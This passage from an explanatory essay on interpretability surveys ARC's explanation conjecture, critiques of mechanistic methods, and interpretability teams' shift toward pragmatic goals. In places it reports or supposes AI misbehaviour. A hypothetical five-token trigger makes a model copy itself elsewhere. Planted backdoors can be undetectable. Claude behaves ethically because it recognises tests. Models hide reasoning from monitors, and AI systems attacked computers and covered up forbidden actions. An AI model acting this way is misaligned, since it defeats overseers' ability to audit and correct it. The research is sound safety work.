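The explanation may be as long as the list of weights, up to a constant factor, and just as incomprehensible to people. For a model with a billion weights, it could take up gigabytes. Suzuki and Wang's figures for how much people can read and remember therefore don't limit it. An explanation of the model that has memorised a million customers' numbers could include them all. The lower bounds on complete explanations don't rule it out either, since they can't exceed the size of the model, apart from a constant. But the weights alone are not enough, because the explanation has to let an algorithm estimate average behaviour quickly.

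The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a term the Center hasn't formally defined. Roughly, it must never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles the behaviour it has examined. Suppose a network takes 100-bit inputs, and an initial analysis of its structure suggests that its average output is 0. It then outputs 1 on the first 100 inputs tried. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would count only those 100 inputs and give 100/2¹⁰⁰, unless an explanation shows why the other inputs should also produce 1.

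The aim is to make every estimate depend on a known reason. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs when a simple calculation predicts 50%. The explanation might be that only 10 of its 100 input bits matter, which leaves 1,024 distinct cases. With so few cases, a difference of one percentage point could easily arise by chance and needs no further explanation, and the algorithm can find the exact figure by running all 1,024.

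*Low probability estimation*, a talk about the Center's work, suggests that the principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. The principle can't do so until someone defines "mechanistic" independently.

### Estimates without running the network

The most complete result so far concerns networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of multilayer perceptrons over normally distributed inputs without running the networks.

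Their method describes the activations at each layer by statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how groups of three or more activations depart from a normal distribution. The method starts with the known cumulants of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's. It replaces each activation function with a polynomial approximation and ignores cumulants above some order *K*. In a wide random network the ignored cumulants have little effect, and the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*^*K*, where *n* is the number of neurons per layer.

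The researchers proved that, for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently small target errors, the method is faster than sampling by a factor of *n*. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the researchers also tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. On networks with two hidden layers, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, they had 10 to 100 times less, and with eight, they did worse than sampling once *K* reached 4. The comparison counts operations rather than running time, and the current code spends most of its time on steps that contribute few operations.

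The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error below 30%. That many samples would usually include no such event. Wu and colleagues hope developers could eventually train models against such estimates, so that a model learns to avoid a disaster that never occurred in training. In a first test on tiny networks, training this way worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

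Random networks have no learned structure, so explanations of them can be empty. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. In a trained network, high-order cumulants can be large, so ignoring them can make the estimate very inaccurate.

| Setting | Explanation needed | Progress |
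| --- | --- | --- |
| Random logic formulas, and permanents of random matrices of 1s and −1s | None | The Center reports methods that compete with sampling |
| Wide random networks with a fixed number of layers | None | Proved for polynomial activation functions |
| Very deep or narrow random networks | Unknown | Open |
| Two-layer networks with a trained second layer | Yes | Partly solved by late 2025 |
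| Fully trained networks | Yes | Open |

The Alignment Research Center has also launched a public contest to improve its methods for random networks.

### Objections and replies

In an online discussion of the conjecture, a commenter objected that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than "we checked, and it's true". A researcher from the Center replied that ordinary coincidences don't need one. Among 1,024 statements that each have a 1% chance of being true, about ten should be true by luck. The principle applies only to coincidences, such as P, that are too unlikely to expect by luck even among that many candidates. The reply answers the objection to the conjecture as stated, but it doesn't show that the structure behind such a coincidence always fits into a short advice string.

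Cryptography raises a different problem. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer could learn anything from its code except what it outputs. A network scrambled this way might still have a short explanation, made up of the original program and the random choices used to scramble it, but nobody could find that explanation from the weights. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) proposes to avoid this problem by watching the training process and recording each piece of structure as it forms. Building the explanation should then take at most about as long as training the model. This would help developers, but not someone who receives only the finished weights.

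Another difficulty is that no analysis of a model's weights can reveal what real inputs it will receive, such as how often people will ask it for help with homework. The Center accepts that developers must learn about the world from samples. It argues that this is safer than sampling the model's behaviour, because training may have shaped the model to look good on tests, and nothing has shaped the world that way.

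The largest gap is that nobody knows what an explanation of a trained network would look like. One idea at the Alignment Research Center comes from AlphaZero. The short program that trains AlphaZero describes its weights completely but is far too slow to use, so the explanation might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last. Michael Winer, who wrote the Center's post and speaks only for himself in it, admitted in June 2026 that he and his colleagues didn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of such structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

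Paul Christiano, who returned to the Center as executive director in 2026, thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. But he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is about as easy as training the network.

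## Whether understanding part of a model is enough

Until someone finds a usable complete explanation of a capable model, anyone who wants to use it safely has to rely on partial ones. Researchers disagree about how much safety partial explanations can provide. Some expect the dangers to lie in whatever a partial explanation leaves out, while others think people can come to understand everything that matters.

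### The case against looking for mechanisms

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that AI models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of components affect one another through weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists rarely start with the smallest parts when they study such systems. Meteorologists don't track individual molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that every decision has a reason short enough to state. A driver who chooses one of two adjacent parking spaces often can't say why, because too many small influences contributed.

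The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, but an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory would take up less than a kilobyte, about a paragraph. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, developers could probably have built a far simpler and more efficient model. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved long ago.

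A one-paragraph explanation of a model would not show that developers could have built a more efficient model. A paragraph that determined every output might be far too slow to run, as full minimax search is for chess, and a paragraph about a single behaviour couldn't replace the model.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about exceptions is better because it also applies to partial explanations. They say that much of a model's complexity deals with cases that no simple rule covers. A summary of the main patterns leaves out those cases, where risks often arise. Suppose a summary correctly predicts how a model will respond to 99.99% of a billion requests. It is wrong about the other 100,000, and the percentage doesn't show whether those responses are harmless quirks or instructions for making a weapon.

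The length of an exception's description doesn't show how important the exception is either. Suppose a model behaves well except when a prompt begins with one particular sequence of five tokens, which makes it try to copy itself to another computer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ such sequences, so specifying the right one takes about 83 bits. The million customers' numbers take 20 million bits, but an auditor may be able to ignore them. An explanation could list every one of those numbers and still miss the only serious danger. Limits on the length of complete explanations, such as the one Suzuki and Wang proved, count both kinds of bits equally.

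Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a series of disappointing results:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. A 2020 study found that they barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values.
- In a 2021 study, the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT seemed to share a pattern. With a different dataset, the same neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentences.
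- DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla that performed one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

They call the returns from such research "roughly nonexistent" and recommend working from the top down. They prefer representation engineering, which involves finding patterns of activity across many neurons and using them to detect or change traits such as honesty. This may well be more practical, but a pattern that tracks honesty in most conversations can still fail in a few, just as a description of a mechanism can.

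### The case for explanatory optimism

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) start from the fact that trained networks can handle inputs that were not in their training data. To do this, a network must have learned regularities in that data, which make shorter descriptions possible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore regard the network's internal computations as an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can try to extract. They call an explanation *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, so matching the outputs alone is not enough.

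This gives researchers something definite to look for, but it may be neither short nor tidy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a network may have memorised some answers or may rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. They also acknowledge several limits on what researchers can extract:

- The best explanation depends on its purpose. A rough one may be enough to steer a model, while a guarantee about its behaviour may require much more precision.
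- Every method makes assumptions. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders, for example, assume that few features are active at once and that each has its own direction.
- An explanation of a model may not explain a system that combines it with tools, repeated calls or other models.
- Accurate descriptions of small parts may not add up to an understanding of the whole.

The most serious obstacle would be what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect a model's behaviour but which people could never understand, even with good teaching. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that such concepts aren't a serious problem. In its strong form, people can understand *everything* important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class", and in its weak form, they can understand *most* of its important behaviour. In both cases, people may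 use notes, tools and as much time as they need.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument for either form, and they leave the complexity class and "most" for others to define. They do suggest that some minds may be able to understand any other mind of the same class, just as any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. But simulating a system doesn't require understanding it. Someone with enough paper could work through a language model's arithmetic by hand and get the right next token without learning why the model produced it. The grandmasters who solved more puzzles after studying AlphaZero's moves are better evidence, though only for a few concepts.

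Proofs that complete explanations must be long don't refute the principle, which covers only what is important and allows people to keep notes. But proving the weak form wouldn't answer Hendrycks and Hiscott. If "most" means the share of variance explained, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest it might, people could understand most of a model without noticing the five-token trigger. So the dispute is largely about whether the parts of a model that matter for safety are also the regular parts.

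In their companion paper on evaluating explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish between how well an explanation fits the data researchers had when they devised it and how well it predicts new data. The pattern in BERT fit the original data well but predicted new data badly. They also warn that different measures of simplicity can give different results. A list of a million random numbers is simple if counted as a single object, but not if measured in bits.

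### Leaving the knowledge opaque

One way to decide which parts of a model matter is to separate its knowledge from its goals. In the LessWrong discussion about inscrutable AI, the participant who proposed understanding only a system's values based the idea on AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI uses a version of Solomonoff's predictor to forecast the results of its actions and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. All its knowledge is in the predictor, and the reward is separate. The participant hoped researchers could find a similar division inside a trained network.

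The participant expected that the values a model learns in training would be unreadable, and suggested replacing them with readable ones. Researchers would then need to know where the values are and how the rest of the model uses them, but not what the old values were.

AlphaZero shows why this could be difficult. The training program specifies its goal of winning in a line or two, while its knowledge of chess takes up tens of millions of weights. But training has shaped the whole network around that goal. Someone who wanted AlphaZero to lose could reverse its estimate of who will win, but it would still give higher probabilities to moves that win.

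For the proposal to work with language models, their values would have to be compact, separable from their knowledge and possible to find.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values the company wants its Claude models to have, but warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect it. To study the values Claude actually expresses, Anthropic researchers had earlier analysed 700,000 conversations and found more than 3,000 distinct values. In *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), they reduced these to four scales, such as one from emotional warmth to rigour, and used 300,000 conversations to compare models and languages.

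This suggests that a few dimensions capture the main patterns in Claude's responses. But the researchers measured only the responses and did not examine the process that produced them. Knowing a model's position on four scales is also little help in predicting whether it would leak a password.

There is some evidence against compactness. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. We would expect this if a model had many separate habits rather than one set of values that guides all its decisions. It could also mean that the model has such a set and training often fails to change it.

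Separating values from knowledge is hard even in principle, because values refer to things in the world. A system that rejects every plan it predicts will injure someone needs a concept of injury. If that concept leaves out slow poisoning, the system may approve a plan to poison someone slowly, even though the part that encodes its values works as intended. Researchers would therefore have to understand at least the concepts that the values depend on.

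*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a model's beliefs about its situation affected its behaviour. In Anthropic's usual alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%.

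This is evidence that researchers can change some of a model's beliefs without retraining the rest of it. It also shows that behaviour can be a poor guide to values when nobody knows what the model believes. The true rate may be higher than 8%, because subtracting the direction only partly solved the problem.

Hendrycks and Hiscott say that they and their colleagues have used representation engineering to edit models' values directly. They also note that models often keep much of their overall behaviour after losing entire layers. If values are similarly spread across a network, replacing them in one place may leave copies elsewhere.

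The evidence that researchers can find particular properties is stronger. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than those using other methods, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

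Training rewards accurate reconstructions but doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace a given description to the part of the activation that led to it, and that the describing model may make up the thoughts it reports. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with other methods, which makes those findings more convincing but doesn't show how often other descriptions are wrong.

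Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three tests for whether a pattern of activity represents something. The pattern must contain information about that thing, the model must use the information, and changing the pattern must be able to mislead the model. Suppose researchers think they have found where a model represents that a user is a child. They should be able to predict from the pattern whether the user is a child. Removing the pattern should make the model worse at adapting its answers, and inserting it should make the model treat an adult as a child. Tests like these can confirm that a pattern matters to a decision, but not that researchers have found every pattern that does, so nobody has established that a language model's values are compact, separable and fully findable.

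### Three demands on an explanation

How much of a model people need to understand depends on what they want to know.

| Demand | Example | What the explanation must cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explain one output | Why did the model delete this file? | The main steps behind that action |
| Find a specified property | Can the model tell when it is being tested? | The parts that affect this property |
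| Rule out any unspecified danger | Would the model ever do anything seriously harmful? | Every part and input that could matter |

A partial explanation can meet the first demand, since most of what a model knows is irrelevant to any one output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version of the Jacobian lens, a tool that could help. The original lens calculates how small changes to a model's activations affect later ones, averages the results over many positions in a text, and uses the average to read out concepts from intermediate layers. Some positions give very noisy results, so the new version groups similar activations, calculates an average for each group, and largely discards the groups that work badly. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate concepts a model used in its reasoning more reliably than the original did. If someone asks a model for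 the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, for instance, a lens like this might show "France" in a middle layer.

Such a readout may explain the answer well enough, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to another question. After an accident, investigators usually want to know whether the same thing could happen again. To find out, they need to identify a property of the model.

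Whether a partial explanation can meet the second demand depends on the answer. One convincing example shows that a model can recognise tests, but to show that it never does, researchers have to cover every possible input. Even then, they may be able to ignore most of the model. Suppose a company never trains its model on customers' numbers, stores them in a separate database and gives the model only the logged-in customer's number. An auditor who checks the database and the login system can establish, without understanding the model, that it has no access to anyone else's number.

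The third demand comes closest to requiring a complete explanation. Without a list of dangers, researchers don't know which parts of a model they can ignore, and any part they leave unexplained might contain something like the five-token trigger. They could still omit some details. If one part were only a list of customers' numbers, they could leave out the numbers once they had shown that the part did nothing else. The proofs about small transformers illustrate how hard that is, because the proven limits on what unexplained parts might do were often far higher than those parts' actual effects.

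Someone might also deliberately hide a danger in a model. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a person who trains certain simple classifiers can plant a trigger that no efficient test can detect, even with access to the weights. The proof doesn't cover language models, and people who train models don't ordinarily try to plant triggers. But it shows that even a thorough examination of a model's weights can miss a hidden trigger.

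Even a complete explanation wouldn't necessarily meet the third demand. A model's weights completely determine its behaviour, but someone still has to notice which behaviour is dangerous. Some dangers arise only when the model uses tools or works with other models, and an explanation of the model alone may not reveal them.

### What interpretability teams now aim for

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that the field had been trying to build the equivalent of an MRI scanner that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model. He believed recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that real MRI scans show which areas of the brain are active during a task but can't trace a thought neuron by neuron, and that the comparison therefore fits their own approach better.

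Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was more pessimistic in an interview later that year. Wiblin, the interviewer, summarises him as thinking that the most ambitious form of the research is probably dead. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as saying that he doesn't see "a realistic world" in which people understand models well enough to give the robust guarantees that some hope for. Such guarantees are close to the third demand.

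In December 2025, Nanda and his colleagues announced that their team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely and would work directly on problems that matter for safety. They judge their progress by tasks with measurable results. For example, they had expected classifiers built on the features of sparse autoencoders to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The team had spent much of 2024 making autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, and they now say it was never clear what a lower but still non-zero error meant. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* credits the field's successes to "highly-incomplete but useful understanding", but doesn't call for more ambitious work to stop.

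Anthropic's team has moved in a similar direction. In the update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand fully how models work, but over the past year has shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also studies how models think at different levels of abstraction, which is closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

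Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Developers often monitor models by reading their written reasoning, but newer models can reason more without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. These investigations correspond to the first demand, and monitoring for particular kinds of misalignment to the second.

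In 2025, many researchers still pursued the older goal of reconstructing how models work. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimated that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers worked on this, while *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated 30 to 60 for pragmatic interpretability. Both estimates came before the change at Anthropic.

The shift has critics on both sides. One long-standing sceptic responded to the Google DeepMind announcement by calling the earlier approach's failure "entirely foreseeable". Another commenter objected that major scientific advances usually come from curiosity, and that Newton could not have predicted how understanding mechanics would change the world. They feared that new researchers would give up on understanding intelligence before learning what that would involve. Others replied that most progress comes from gradual improvements,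 and one expected these to reduce the risks from AI substantially even if nothing ever "solves" alignment.
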